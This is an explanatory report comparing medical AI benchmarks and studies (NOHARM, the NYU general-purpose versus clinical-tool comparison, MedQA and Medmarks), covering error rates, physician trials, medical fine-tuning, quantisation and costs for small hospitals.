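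Scores also fell when irrelevant details changed, and the weaker models lost proportionally more. But Wu and colleagues measured this by taking a model's worst score across several variants of a case, which will be below its average whenever its answers vary. If a model scored either 60% or 80% at random on each attempt, its worst score in ten attempts would almost always be 60%, even if the case stayed the same. Random variation probably explains some of the reported loss. The inconsistency still matters to a doctor who asks once and acts on the reply, whatever its cause.

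Progress on NOHARM has been slower than on exams such as MedQA. Across all the models, those that scored higher on other benchmarks tended to do better on NOHARM too, and the typical benchmark accounted for 53% of the variation in severe-error rates. Among the top half of models, it accounted for 9%. The group concludes that general ability and clinical safety are no longer closely linked among the most advanced models. That may be true, but a correlation tends to shrink when the comparison is limited to models with similar scores, and a five-point margin of error would hide most real differences among them.

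A second model can catch some errors. The researchers tried having one model revise another's advice, and having a final model combine several independent replies. These arrangements did not always help. The three best all ended with GPT-5.5, the strongest model involved. Taken together, they had a higher F1 and fewer severe errors than GPT-5.5 alone. A clinic that asks a weaker model to check a stronger one may end up with worse advice.

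### Why these are not rates of injury

NOHARM scores the harm that could result if someone followed a reply exactly and did nothing else. In the invented case, reply A counts as potentially severe because a missed bowel cancer can kill. But most men with this kind of anaemia do not have bowel cancer, and many family doctors would order the examination whatever the model wrote. Severe harm occurs only if the patient has the dangerous condition, the model and the doctor both miss it, and nobody corrects the mistake in time.

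The cases are also unusual because doctors found them hard enough to send to a specialist, and the group then selected those with clinical significance. Wu and colleagues caution against reading the percentages as rates of real clinical events. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) similarly warns in its supplement that good results on clinical reasoning tasks do not establish safety in real care.

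Klaus and MacCarthy blur this distinction. They write that GPT-5.5 gives potentially severely harmful health answers almost one time in ten, and find this more alarming because over 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health. Most of those people are not asking about a case that a family doctor could not resolve, so errors could be less common. But they also have no doctor to notice what the reply left out, so each error could be more likely to cause actual harm. NOHARM's results can't show which effect is larger.

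The benchmark may also miss some errors. Precision covers only recommendations that match an action on the rubric, so a bizarre and dangerous suggestion that none of the eight original models produced could go unpenalized. An essential step that all eight overlooked might likewise never have reached the raters. The benchmark can also overcount errors, because the marking can treat an action as missing when the reply implies it without stating it.

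### Do long lists win?

A benchmark in which most errors are omissions can reward models for recommending everything. Wu and colleagues found that recall rose with the length of the reply, and they lower the recall score of replies longer than 1,573 characters (about 250 words). Longer replies still had higher recall after this correction.

The weights also favour recommending too much over recommending too little. A reply to the anaemia question that recommends all four appropriate actions and no transfusion has an F1 of 100%. If it also recommended ten needless tests that the physicians rate as mildly harmful, its F1 would fall only to 82/92, or 89%, before any deduction for length. Leaving out the bowel examination would reduce the F1 to zero. The rate of severe errors has no deduction for length.

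Weighting a missed cancer far above an unneeded blood test is reasonable, and the group reports that the ranking of models barely changes without the rule that sets severe cases to zero. But the raters considered only medical harm to the patient, not cost or the burden on the health system. Ten extra tests that are an annoyance at Stanford could, in a clinic with one nurse and a laboratory two hours away, use up the time and money needed for the bowel examination.

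MedSafe-Dx, a benchmark from the health-technology company Cortico, addresses this more directly by penalizing both unnecessary escalations and missed cases. Claude Opus 5.5, which is newer than the models in NOHARM's July results, scores highest of the 20 models tested, with 73.5 points out of 100. The next four are too close together to rank. However, the patients are synthetic, so the test lacks the realism that is NOHARM's main strength.

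### Physicians with and without a model

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised trial on the same cases. They recruited 101 fully qualified American physicians, mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine, and about half of them from academic hospitals. Each wrote management plans for six cases, two in each of three arms:

- In the conventional arm, they could search the internet and use reference works such as UpToDate, but no AI tools.
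- In the AI-assisted arm, they also had a chat window with GPT-5.4, the strongest model available at the time.
- In the any-resource arm, they could use that chat window, other chatbots and commercial clinical tools.

In this crossover design, each physician works under every condition, so differences in skill between physicians largely cancel out. The group varied the order of the conditions and marked the 606 plans the same way as the models' replies.

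Plans from both arms with AI scored significantly higher than those from the conventional arm, but the gain closed only a small part of the gap between unaided physicians and the best models working alone.

One reason is that many physicians barely used the AI. The chat window was available for 404 of the plans, and physicians sent it a message for about 220. The median number of messages was one, and sending more was not associated with better scores. Plans that physicians wrote using AI scored higher than the rest, but this comparison is not randomised, and physicians who chose to use it may have differed in skill or had different cases.

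The other reason is that physicians left out good advice from the model. The group examined 230 cases in which 75 physicians had consulted GPT-5.4 and found that a substantial number of its appropriate suggestions were missing from the final plan, including some that the raters considered highly beneficial. The group sorted these omissions by severity but did not report which kinds of action physicians left out most often. The closest evidence comes from the plans physicians wrote unaided. Compared with the models, a larger share of physicians' errors involved counselling, such as telling a patient which symptoms should bring them back, and a smaller share involved ordering tests.

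Some of this gap may come from differences in what doctors and models write down. A busy doctor may warn every patient about danger signs but leave the warning out of a plan for a colleague, whereas a model writes everything down. Doctors and models get credit only for what they write, and the rubric was developed from language models' suggestions. The trial therefore probably overstates how far models are ahead of doctors in practice. The gain from AI help is harder to explain this way, but a physician might simply write a fuller plan after seeing a model's list.

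An earlier trial, BIDMC's *Better Together* (2025), suggests caution about the most serious errors. When physicians worked on hypothetical cases, 3.7% of answers given with GPT-4 had the potential for mild to moderate harm, compared with 5.3% of those given with conventional resources. The potential for severe harm was nearly the same in both groups. The worst mistakes may also have changed little in the newer trial despite the higher average F1, although GPT-5.4 is much stronger than GPT-4 and the F1 score penalises severe errors heavily.

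### Newer systems and smaller clinics

ARISE, the Stanford–Harvard research network behind the study, runs a public leaderboard for the benchmark. Anyone with a working system can enter, and ARISE reviews the results before publishing them. ARISE's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard* estimates the computing cost of a full run at $125 to $400 for a large frontier model. Even a small hospital could afford that, although it could not afford to have 29 physicians write a rubric for its own patients.

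The highest score reported so far is 88.6%, which Medscape, a medical information company, announced for its Clarus model in November 2026. AMBOSS reports an F1 of 86.15% for its own tool, which matches the best rival score in Medscape's announcement. A lead of two or three points on 100 cases means little, and Medscape's figure comes from a press release. Wu and colleagues have made the dataset public, so developers can now tune a system to these cases, deliberately or not. High scores from later models will therefore be weaker evidence of safety than the July results were.

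The bigger problem for a clinic with few resources is that all 100 cases came from Stanford, a wealthy academic centre in California. Where possible, the group assigned specialists from different institutions to the same case, which reduces the influence of Stanford's habits, but it acknowledges that the ratings reflect practice at academic centres. The cases also leave out hospital inpatients and straightforward visits to a family doctor, which make up much of a small clinic's work.

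A rural doctor who reads "refer for a bowel examination" may need to know what to do if the wait is eight months, but the rubric gives no separate credit for a good second-best plan. The mix of diseases also differs, so a model that gives good advice on fevers in California may suggest malaria too late elsewhere. Gaps in a model's knowledge probably make its advice worse in both places, so the broad ranking of strong and weak models may carry over better than the percentages. Rural clinics often have no specialist to ask. On these cases, the advice of every model tested had less potential for harm than doing nothing, which is the best argument in NOHARM for letting such clinics use a model.

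## General-purpose models against clinical AI tools: the NYU comparison

Clinical AI tools usually search medical papers and guidelines, then use a language model to answer from what they find. Their makers present this as a remedy for the facts that general-purpose chatbots invent, according to *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026). In NOHARM, the four clinical tools had the lowest rates of potentially severe error, which seems to support the makers. But on 12 June 2026, a month before those results came out, researchers at NYU Langone Health in New York reported the opposite in *Nature Medicine*. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all beat two widely used clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on three sets of questions.

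### Exams, conversations and real queries

In December 2025, the NYU group posted an earlier version of the study, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 against the same two tools. One of the journal's reviewers objected that no physician had judged any of the answers. The group then switched to newer general-purpose models and added a third stage with physicians (*Peer Review File*, 2026).

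The first stage used 500 randomly chosen MedQA questions. Gemini answered 97.4% correctly, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The other two general-purpose models also outscored both tools. The 95% confidence intervals are 86.6% to 92.0% for OpenEvidence and 85.3% to 90.9% for UpToDate. With 500 questions, Gemini's margin of error is about 1.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain its lead.

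The second stage used 500 single-message prompts from HealthBench. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the three general-purpose models being tested, also voted on whether each reply met the criteria.

The third stage used 100 queries that clinicians had typed into NYU's private version of GPT during routine care. The systems compared also included Google AI Overview, the summary that appears above Google's search results. Twelve US physicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written each one. Three physicians rated each answer.

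| System | HealthBench | Physicians' average score (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | Not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 61.3% | 3.17 |

The third stage is the best evidence in the study because no model could have seen the queries in training. The physicians often disagreed about individual answers, usually by a single point, and their agreement on exact scores was only 0.10 to 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But each average comes from 300 ratings, and all 12 physicians ranked the three general-purpose models above the two clinical tools.

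OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, scoring 2.84. If the overall score is a plain average of the four dimensions, OpenEvidence averaged 3.37 on the other three, so unclear writing explains part of its lower overall score. The group concluded that the tool's weakness was "communication, not knowledge".

UpToDate gave no answer to 19% of the queries, compared with 1% to 3% for OpenEvidence and the three general-purpose models and 6% for Google AI Overview, so its average score depends heavily on how the physicians scored refusals. If they gave every refusal the lowest score, the answers UpToDate gave averaged about 3.7, about the same as Gemini's. A doctor who gets no answer at least knows to look elsewhere, but a clinic with no other reference would have no answer to about one question in five.

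The physicians also flagged answers that were harmful or contained invented facts, and the frequency of these answers did not differ significantly among the systems. Because the comparison used only 100 queries, this is weak evidence that the systems are equally safe.

### Could retrieval have hurt?

The NYU group suggested that the search might be the cause. Retrieval can lower a model's accuracy if it brings back the wrong material or the model uses the material badly. For example, a doctor might ask which antibiotic to give a pregnant woman with a urinary infection, and the search might return a guideline for women who are not pregnant. A model that would have answered correctly from memory may then recommend a drug from that guideline.

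But the group also turned on web search for the general-purpose models, so both kinds of system could retrieve sources. If retrieval caused the gap, the clinical tools must have searched worse or used weaker models to read the results. The tools' makers publish neither their search methods nor their underlying models, and the group acknowledged that this makes the cause hard to determine. Bad retrieval should also have reduced correctness more than clarity, but the group did not report that pattern for OpenEvidence. The group also gave a simpler explanation, that the newest general-purpose models are very strong.

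Timing may also have helped the general-purpose models. The clinical tools' MedQA scores are identical in the 2025 preprint and the published study, although the group had replaced all three general-purpose models. The group used OpenEvidence in September 2025 and February 2026, and UpToDate in November 2025 and February 2026. The matching scores suggest it kept the autumn answers for MedQA and compared them with general-purpose models from February. Timing can't be the main explanation, because the older GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had already beaten both tools, with 96.2% and 94.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 91.4%, had no statistically significant lead over either tool.

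### Why NOHARM came out the other way

The four clinical tools in NOHARM came from OpenEvidence, Doximity, AMBOSS and Glass Health. OpenEvidence was the only clinical tool in both studies, so the studies do not conflict on UpToDate.

A third study also favoured OpenEvidence. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 US physicians compare pairs of answers without knowing their source. When physicians judged accuracy, OpenEvidence's answers won more often than they lost, by 25 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18 to 31). Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5 lost more often than it won, by 21 points.

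| | NYU study | NOHARM | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Exam questions, HealthBench prompts and queries to NYU's GPT | Written requests to specialists at Stanford | Queries to OpenEvidence, plus some HealthBench prompts |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Typing into its website | Direct software connection (API) | API |
| When tested | September 2025 and February 2026 | May to June 2026 | June 2026 |
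| Judges | Answer key, three language models, 12 physicians | Language models applying physicians' ratings | 149 physicians |

Wu and colleagues found direct evidence that the means of access matters. They tested several clinical products by typing in cases and through an API, and every product tested both ways scored lower when they typed. However, they did the typing some weeks before the API tests, and one company was updating its system at the time. OpenEvidence may also have improved between the NYU tests and the summer. Either the means of access or the earlier test date could have lowered its score at NYU.

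Differences between the tasks may also help explain the results. NOHARM scores a reply on whether it covers every important action and gives no credit for clarity, which was OpenEvidence's weakest point at NYU. Eric Oermann, the NYU study's senior author, told Palmer that NYU's doctors tended to ask GPT short questions, whereas the OpenEvidence queries in Feng and colleagues' study were far longer. A tool that gives thorough answers may do well on a complicated referral but annoy a doctor who wants one fact.

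In NOHARM, the clinical tools as a group outperformed the four best general-purpose models under every prompt, though the size of the gap varied. When Wu and colleagues asked for a complete plan, general-purpose models did better, while the clinical tools did worse, probably because their makers had already built in suitable instructions.

The choice of judge probably affected the HealthBench result. Feng and colleagues' physicians preferred OpenEvidence on HealthBench prompts too, by 14 points for accuracy, whereas NYU's panel of models scored it at least 14 points below each general-purpose model. When Feng and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as the judge instead of physicians, it favoured its own answers, and its rankings tended to be the reverse of the physicians'. But bias in model judges can't explain why NYU's 12 physicians also preferred the general-purpose models. And in NOHARM, the clinical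 tools beat Gemini even though Gemini models did the grading.

Other explanations are more speculative. NYU drew its real queries from GPT users and Feng and colleagues drew theirs from OpenEvidence users, so each set may suit the kind of system it came from. The companies in NOHARM had also seen their own results from the manual tests, and some sample cases, before the final scores came out. Wu and colleagues kept 70% of the cases private and found no sign that any system had memorised the public ones, but a company could still have adjusted its tool to write fuller plans. Running one version of OpenEvidence on both sets of questions would help settle the matter, but the NYU group has released only samples of its queries.

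### The makers' replies

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. The company said the general-purpose models had trained on the benchmark answers. It also accused the NYU group of hiding a conflict of interest, saying the paper appeared after OpenEvidence had refused NYU's request for API access for NYU's own medical AI. The group first submitted the paper on 1 December 2025, more than six months before publication, but that date alone doesn't show whether the work began before or after the refusal. Oermann said the authors had made the required disclosures and stood by the results.

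UpToDate objected to the small sample and the lack of a rigorous clinical standard for judging the answers. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer at UpToDate's owner, told Palmer that language models acting as judges reward "family resemblance". The objections about training data and automated judges hold for the first two stages but do not apply to the physicians' ratings, which Spichak's two outside experts found the most compelling part.

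All three studies have commercial ties. In the preprint, Oermann disclosed consulting for Google, whose model ranked first both on MedQA and in the physicians' evaluation. Several leaders of NOHARM also consult for Google or its AI lab DeepMind, although their result was unfavorable to Google's models. Feng and colleagues have no affiliation with OpenEvidence, but the company approached them three days after the NYU study appeared, supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation. About half of these had OpenEvidence accounts, and those without accounts preferred its answers less strongly.

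### A perfect score on MedQA

In September 2026, OpenEvidence announced that a new model, Darwin, had correctly answered all 660 questions in a MedQA test. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*. These scores correspond to two, five and six wrong answers, respectively.

The result shows that Darwin very rarely misses a question of this type. If its true error rate is $p$, the chance of no errors in 660 independent questions is $(1-p)^{660}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives $p=0.45\%$, so a rate above about one in 220 is unlikely. Darwin's two-question lead over Fable 5 could easily be chance, so it doesn't establish that Darwin is better. With four models at 99% or above, MedQA can no longer separate the best systems.

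The score may not measure only knowledge either. MedQA has been public since 2020, and OpenEvidence's own complaint about training data applies to any model developed since then. Liu and colleagues found MedQA questions that lacked a necessary figure or had an ambiguous answer. If the 660 questions include some of these, a perfect score suggests some memorisation or luck. If someone removed them, the score is not directly comparable with scores on the standard test of 1,273 questions.

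Models can also do well on tests of medical knowledge but poorly on patient cases. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested ten models on Chinese-language questions. Out of a perfect score of 1, they scored 0.975 to 0.997 on knowledge of guidelines but only 0.182 to 0.447 on real-world laboratory cases. In those cases, the models were fairly good at picking out the relevant clinical information (0.770 on average) but poor at matching it to evidence (0.165) and making recommendations (0.160).

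Darwin's score also doesn't reflect what most doctors use. OpenEvidence offers Darwin only to partner institutions and researchers. Ordinary users get Osler, which answers in under five seconds, or two slower models that search more. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model* reports that the company announced a perfect score on the US licensing exam in August 2025. In September, the NYU group began testing the public website, which scored 89.6% on similar questions. The company may have used a stronger model for its own test than the one on the website, though the questions also differed.

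OpenEvidence says that Darwin also beat the other three models on NOHARM. In the same announcement, it warned that such benchmarks test a model working alone, while the real question is whether the model helps a doctor make better decisions.

### Choosing for a small hospital

The evidence does not justify paying more for a product just because it is medical, or avoiding a medical product because of the NYU study. For complicated cases, NOHARM favours the clinical tools, and its results are newer than NYU's. The clinical tools also take less skill to set up, which matters in a hospital with nobody to write and test prompts. For short questions, the NYU physicians' ratings favour a general-purpose model. Adam Rodman, a senior author of NOHARM, told Spichak that he does the reverse, looking up a drug dose in OpenEvidence and taking a tricky case to a general-purpose model.

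Some users may choose a tool based on price. OpenEvidence's three standard models are free to US clinicians (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*), and the company built its business on advertising to them. Clinics outside the United States can't count on that free access. Doximity sells its assistant through contracts with more than 150 health systems (Fortune, 2026).

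Secrecy is a problem with both kinds of tool, since the makers of GPT, Gemini and Claude do not publish their weights or training data either. But general-purpose models come with version numbers and an API, so a hospital can at least record which model it tested. Feng and colleagues could identify OpenEvidence only by the date they used it. If the company changes the product, a hospital's earlier test may no longer apply, and the hospital may not know. OpenEvidence and Doximity told Palmer they would be selective about giving researchers API access.

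Clinical tools partly make up for this by citing their sources. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) checked 4,979 of OpenEvidence's citations and confirmed none as fabricated. The study did not check whether the sources support the answers, so a doctor still has to read the cited paper when the decision is serious.

A small hospital could run its own trial by giving two systems 100 old questions, with patients' details removed, and having its doctors compare the answers blind. The trial would reveal frequent refusals, unclear answers or advice that depends on a scanner the hospital doesn't have, but it would not reliably show which system is safer. If the true rates of severe error were 4% and 9%, the hospital would need about 380 separate cases for each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

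## What model size and medical training add: the Medmarks benchmark

A hospital that wants to keep patients' text on its own computers needs an open-weight model, and often a small one. It can use a general-purpose model or a medical model, which is one trained further on medical text or tasks. Medmarks, which Warner and colleagues published in May 2026, can help a hospital choose both the size and the type because it covers 61 models of very different sizes, six of them medical. It covers 71 configurations when variants such as compressed copies are included.

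All of the models were tested on 19 benchmarks with answers that software can check. Only 12 were tested on the other 11 benchmarks, which use open questions and language models as judges. The newest closed models in the comparison, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, already have successors. Sophont, the company that led the work, promises continual updates to the public leaderboard in its post *Medmarks v0.1, a new LLM benchmark suite of medical tasks*.

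### What a win rate measures

The group ranks models by mean win rate. On each benchmark, a model gets one point for every other model it outscores and half a point for a tie. Dividing by the number of opponents gives its win rate $W_d$ on benchmark $d$. If that benchmark has $N_d$ questions, the overall figure is

$$\text{mean win rate}=\frac{\sum_d \log(N_d)\,W_d}{\sum_d \log(N_d)}$$

The logarithm keeps the big benchmarks from swamping the small ones. A benchmark with 10,000 questions counts twice as much as one with 100. Here are three invented models, and a fourth that joins later:

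| Invented model | Accuracy, 100 questions | Accuracy, 10,000 questions | Win rate among A, B and C | Win rate after D joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| B | 89% | 31% | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| C | 40% | 29% | 0 | 0.33 |
| D | 20% | 20% | | 0 |

A and B have the same average accuracy, but B ranks higher because it wins on the larger benchmark. C gets no credit for finishing third, whether it is 49 points behind or one. Adding D raises C's win rate to 0.33, although C answers no more questions correctly than before.

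A win rate of 0.5 therefore means that a model is average among those tested, not that it got half the answers right. The win rate also depends on which other models are included. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 30B each appear four times, at different levels of compression, so a model slightly better than both can gain eight wins. Win rates make it possible to combine benchmarks with different scoring scales, but a hospital can't use them to work out how often a model will be wrong.

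### Larger models usually win

| Class | Parameters | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | Under 7 billion | 0.373 |
| Small | 7 to 19 billion | 0.455 |
| Medium | 20 to 40 billion | 0.502 |
| Large open-weight | Over 40 billion, on one server | 0.546 |
| Closed | Not published | 0.645 |

These averages do not quite match the paper's full list of models. Averaging the win rates in that list gives 0.559 for the large open-weight models and 0.637 for the five closed ones. This reduces the gap from 0.099 to 0.078. The best open-weight model, GLM 4.7, has a win rate of 0.620, almost the same as GPT-5.2's 0.624. Gemini 3 Pro Preview has the highest, at 0.663.

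The classes also differ in more than size, since a company that can afford a huge model may have better data and training methods. Comparisons within one model family reduce these other differences. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 score 0.489 with 4 billion parameters, 0.537 with 14 billion and 0.603 with 235 billion. Google's Gemma 3 improves from 0.321 with 4 billion to 0.438 with 12 billion, but only to 0.461 with 27 billion.

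Model size affects accuracy most on the easy questions about medical billing and diagnosis codes in MedConceptsQA, where large models average 94.5% and tiny ones 41.4%. On LongHealth, which asks for facts from long patient records, large models get about 87% and tiny ones 57% to 70%. The gap narrows to about 14 points on MedXpertQA, a set of specialist questions with around ten options each, where large models average about 29% and tiny ones 15%. That gap is small only because large models also get most of these questions wrong, so it doesn't justify using a tiny model on hard cases.

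Some small models do far better than expected for their size. Qwen3 4B beats the average small model, and Qwen3 14B beats the average medium one. Qwen3 14B also matches Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, an older model five times its size. Warner and colleagues say Qwen3 30B beats the average large model, but on their full list both score 0.559. IBM's Granite 4.0H Tiny has enough parameters to count as small but scores below the average tiny model. A hospital that chooses by parameter count alone could easily buy more hardware to run a worse model.

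### The same model before and after medical training

The clearest test of medical training compares a medical model with the general-purpose model its developer started from. The table also gives the H100 processor hours each model needed for the 19 benchmarks.

| General-purpose model | Medical model | Win rate, before and after | H100 hours, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | 0.321, 0.378 | 3, 25 |
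| Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B | 0.461, 0.502 | 6, 40 |
| Ling Flash 2.0 | AntAngelMed 100B | 0.517, 0.552 | 17, 69 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Baichuan M2 | 0.500, 0.552 | 6, 47 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | Baichuan M3 | 0.603, 0.598 | 403, 241 |

Four of the five medical models improved on their starting point. MedGemma 27B's gain of 0.041 moved it from 51st to 36th of the 71 configurations, and Warner and colleagues report that gains held on most of the benchmarks. AntAngelMed's gain is less certain. It is 0.035 in the text and the full list, but the scores in another table in the paper are 0.489 for AntAngelMed and 0.487 for its starting point, which would be almost no gain.

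The four medical models that improved also took at least four times as much processor time as the models they were built from. Baichuan M2 is a reasoning model and its starting point is not, so its gain mixes the effects of medical training and reasoning. MedGemma's gain may also be mixed, if the extra time went into longer reasoning before each answer. Medmarks also used each developer's recommended settings, so MedGemma 27B ran without random sampling and Gemma 3 ran with it. Several of the benchmarks have public training questions, so a medical model may have been trained on very similar ones. For these reasons, 0.041 is probably an upper estimate of what medical knowledge alone added.

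Newer general-purpose models can match or beat models trained for medicine. Qwen3 30B scores 0.559, narrowly beating Baichuan M2, and Qwen3 8B matches MedGemma 27B with less than a third of its parameters. A hospital that has paid for a medical model may find that a free general-purpose model is just as good a year later.

Medical training looks more valuable on the open questions, which are closer to what doctors ask. Baichuan M3 had a win rate of 0.568 on them, against 0.516 for the model it was built from, and Baichuan M2 had 0.476 against 0.413 for Qwen3 30B. These rates compare only the 12 models tested on the open questions, and the judges were language models, which can grade answers wrongly. Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first on the checkable benchmarks but eighth on the open questions.

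Further training can also damage other skills. When the group gave models a calculator for medical sums such as risk scores, Baichuan M3 appeared to have lost its starting model's ability to use it. A hospital that wants a model to look up records or calculate doses should test those functions separately.

### Two studies that found less benefit

*Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?* (Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau, 2026) tested 77 models on three sets of difficult questions. Many of the open-weight models, including medical ones, did worse than guessing. One question describes a man whose lips and tongue swell after a football hits him in the face. He has had such swelling before. Llama 3.3 70B chose epinephrine, the usual drug for a severe allergic reaction, but the man has an inherited disorder that causes swelling, and the best treatment among the answer choices was fresh frozen plasma.

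Most of the questions were chosen because fewer than half of the systems in an earlier study had answered them correctly. This selection favours questions with a tempting wrong answer, which makes scores below chance less surprising. Formatting may also have lowered the scores. When the researchers removed the letters from the options and asked for the full text of the answer, one very small model scored 1.3% on a set where guessing gave 24%, a result that is hard to explain by ignorance alone. Warner and colleagues found that medical and small models were especially likely to fail to follow formatting instructions, so they wrote a more lenient marking program.

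The results do not show that medical training is useless. MedGemma 27B beat Gemma 3 27B on ten of the 11 groups of questions and tied on the other. MedGemma 4B, however, did worse than Gemma 3 4B on eight of the 11, the reverse of the result in Medmarks. Four models with 70 billion parameters suggest what made the difference:

| Model | Further training | Hard MedQA questions | mARC-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
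| Llama 3.3 70B | None in medicine or long reasoning | 16.3% | 41.7% |
| Aloe Beta 70B | Medical | 16.7% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Reasoning | 33.3% | 36.0% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-70B | Medical and reasoning | 50.7% | 34.0% |
| Guessing | | 23.0% | 23.0% |

On the exam questions, medical training alone barely raised the score, reasoning training doubled it, and the model with both did best. The four models also differ in other ways, so the comparison only suggests that the training caused these differences. On mARC-QA, where the questions are designed so that familiar answers are wrong, the plain Llama model did best of the four. Among closed models, OpenAI's o3 got 78% of the hard MedQA questions and 68% on mARC-QA, so a hospital limited to the open-weight models of early 2025 had to accept much lower accuracy.

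The wording of the prompt could matter as much as the training. Merenda and colleagues found that MedGemma 27B's score on the hard MedQA questions fell from 33% to 12% when they asked it to reason step by step, but rose to 40% when they showed it three solved examples. HuatuoGPT-o1-72B's score barely changed.

In *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reached the stronger conclusion that emergency departments may not need medical models at all. The group, mostly at the University of Calgary, wanted models that would run on hardware a Canadian hospital could afford. They compared nine general-purpose models with eight medical ones, all from 2024 or earlier and nearly all with 9 billion parameters or fewer.

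As a contest between two kinds of model, this was not a fair match. The medical group included old programs for summarising or simplifying text, and one for picking out medical terms in Chinese. The general-purpose group had an odd result too. Gemma 2 9B got 28% on MedQA, close to guessing, which points to a fault in the set-up. The useful evidence is a single pair:

| Model | MedMCQA | MedQA | PubMedQA |
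|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 57.5% | 59.7% | 74.8% |
| Medical-Llama-3-8B | 53.7% | 57.2% | 74.0% |

Only the difference on MedMCQA, a set of more than 4,000 questions from Indian entrance exams, is clearly too large to be due to chance. A second medical version of Llama 3 8B did worse still. Individual users had posted both versions on a model-sharing site, whereas Google developed MedGemma. The most likely reading of all three studies is that medical training gives a modest gain when done carefully but can make a model worse when done carelessly. This matters for small hospitals, which are more likely to attempt training cheaply. NYU's Lang1 and Germany's DeFineMed, described later, test what more deliberate training can do.

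### Fitting a model onto modest hardware

Compression, or quantisation, stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 60 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits, 30 at 8 bits and 15 at 4 bits, plus some working memory. Warner and colleagues compared the non-reasoning version of Qwen3 30B at all three precisions. Its win rate was 0.532 at 16 and 8 bits and 0.525 at 4 bits. (The paper lists a much larger loss for the reasoning version at 4 bits, but that figure is out of order in a sorted list and is probably a misprint.) The 4-bit loss is small compared with the gap between size classes, so a compressed larger model is usually a better choice than an uncompressed smaller one for a hospital with limited computer memory. Compression harms smaller models more, and going below 4 bits does more damage.

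Switching to a much smaller model lowers accuracy far more. In *Locally-deployed vs. cloud-based AI in healthcare* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026), doctors at a hospital in Hanzhong, China, gave 1,000 MedQA questions to DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and to DeepSeek-R1:8b, which fits on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. The large model got 89.5% right and the small one 55.0%. Despite its name, the small model is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to imitate the large model's reasoning, not a compressed copy of the large model. The doctors ran the small model at 4 bits, but given the Medmarks results, its size probably explains most of the loss.

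He and colleagues estimate that the full model needs at least 350 gigabytes of graphics memory, so a small clinic could not run it. They used it over the internet instead, where 4.6% of first attempts failed, compared with 0.2% on the laptop. The laptop's lower failure rate would help a clinic with a poor connection, but it hardly makes up for being 34 points less accurate.

Small models are also more sensitive to the order of the options in a multiple-choice question. Warner and colleagues ran most of these benchmarks once in the original order and twice with the options shuffled, and small models' scores generally varied more. Order also affected Grok 4, a frontier model, whose score on mARC-QA varied by 11 points with shuffling and by only 2 when the order stayed the same. A doctor who types in three suspected diagnoses may therefore get a different answer by listing them in a different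 order, and can check this quickly by trying a second order.

### When a free model costs more per question

Open-weight models are free to download, but running them costs more the more tokens they generate. On Medmarks, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged fewer than 500 tokens per answer, while the open-weight GLM 4.7 used about 2,700 and ranked slightly lower. At $2 per hour for an H100, GLM 4.7 cost about 0.8 cents per question, more than the cheapest closed models. Among the closed models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4 cost roughly ten times as much per question as the others.

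That estimate assumes the processors are always busy. A server with eight H100s costs $384 a day at the same rate, whether or not anyone uses it, so it would have to answer about 50,000 questions a day to reach 0.8 cents per question. At 500 questions a day, each would cost 77 cents. But the group did not tune its software for each model, so a skilled engineer could probably lower the cost.

Choosing a more economical open-weight model makes a bigger difference. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B, at its medium reasoning setting, had a win rate of 0.577 and cost $11 in processor time for all 19 benchmarks, compared with $937 for GLM 4.7. Switching the smaller gpt-oss 20B from low to high reasoning raised its win rate from 0.482 to 0.536, but also raised the cost from about $2 to $44. The higher setting is still worth the cost for a clinic with few questions a day.

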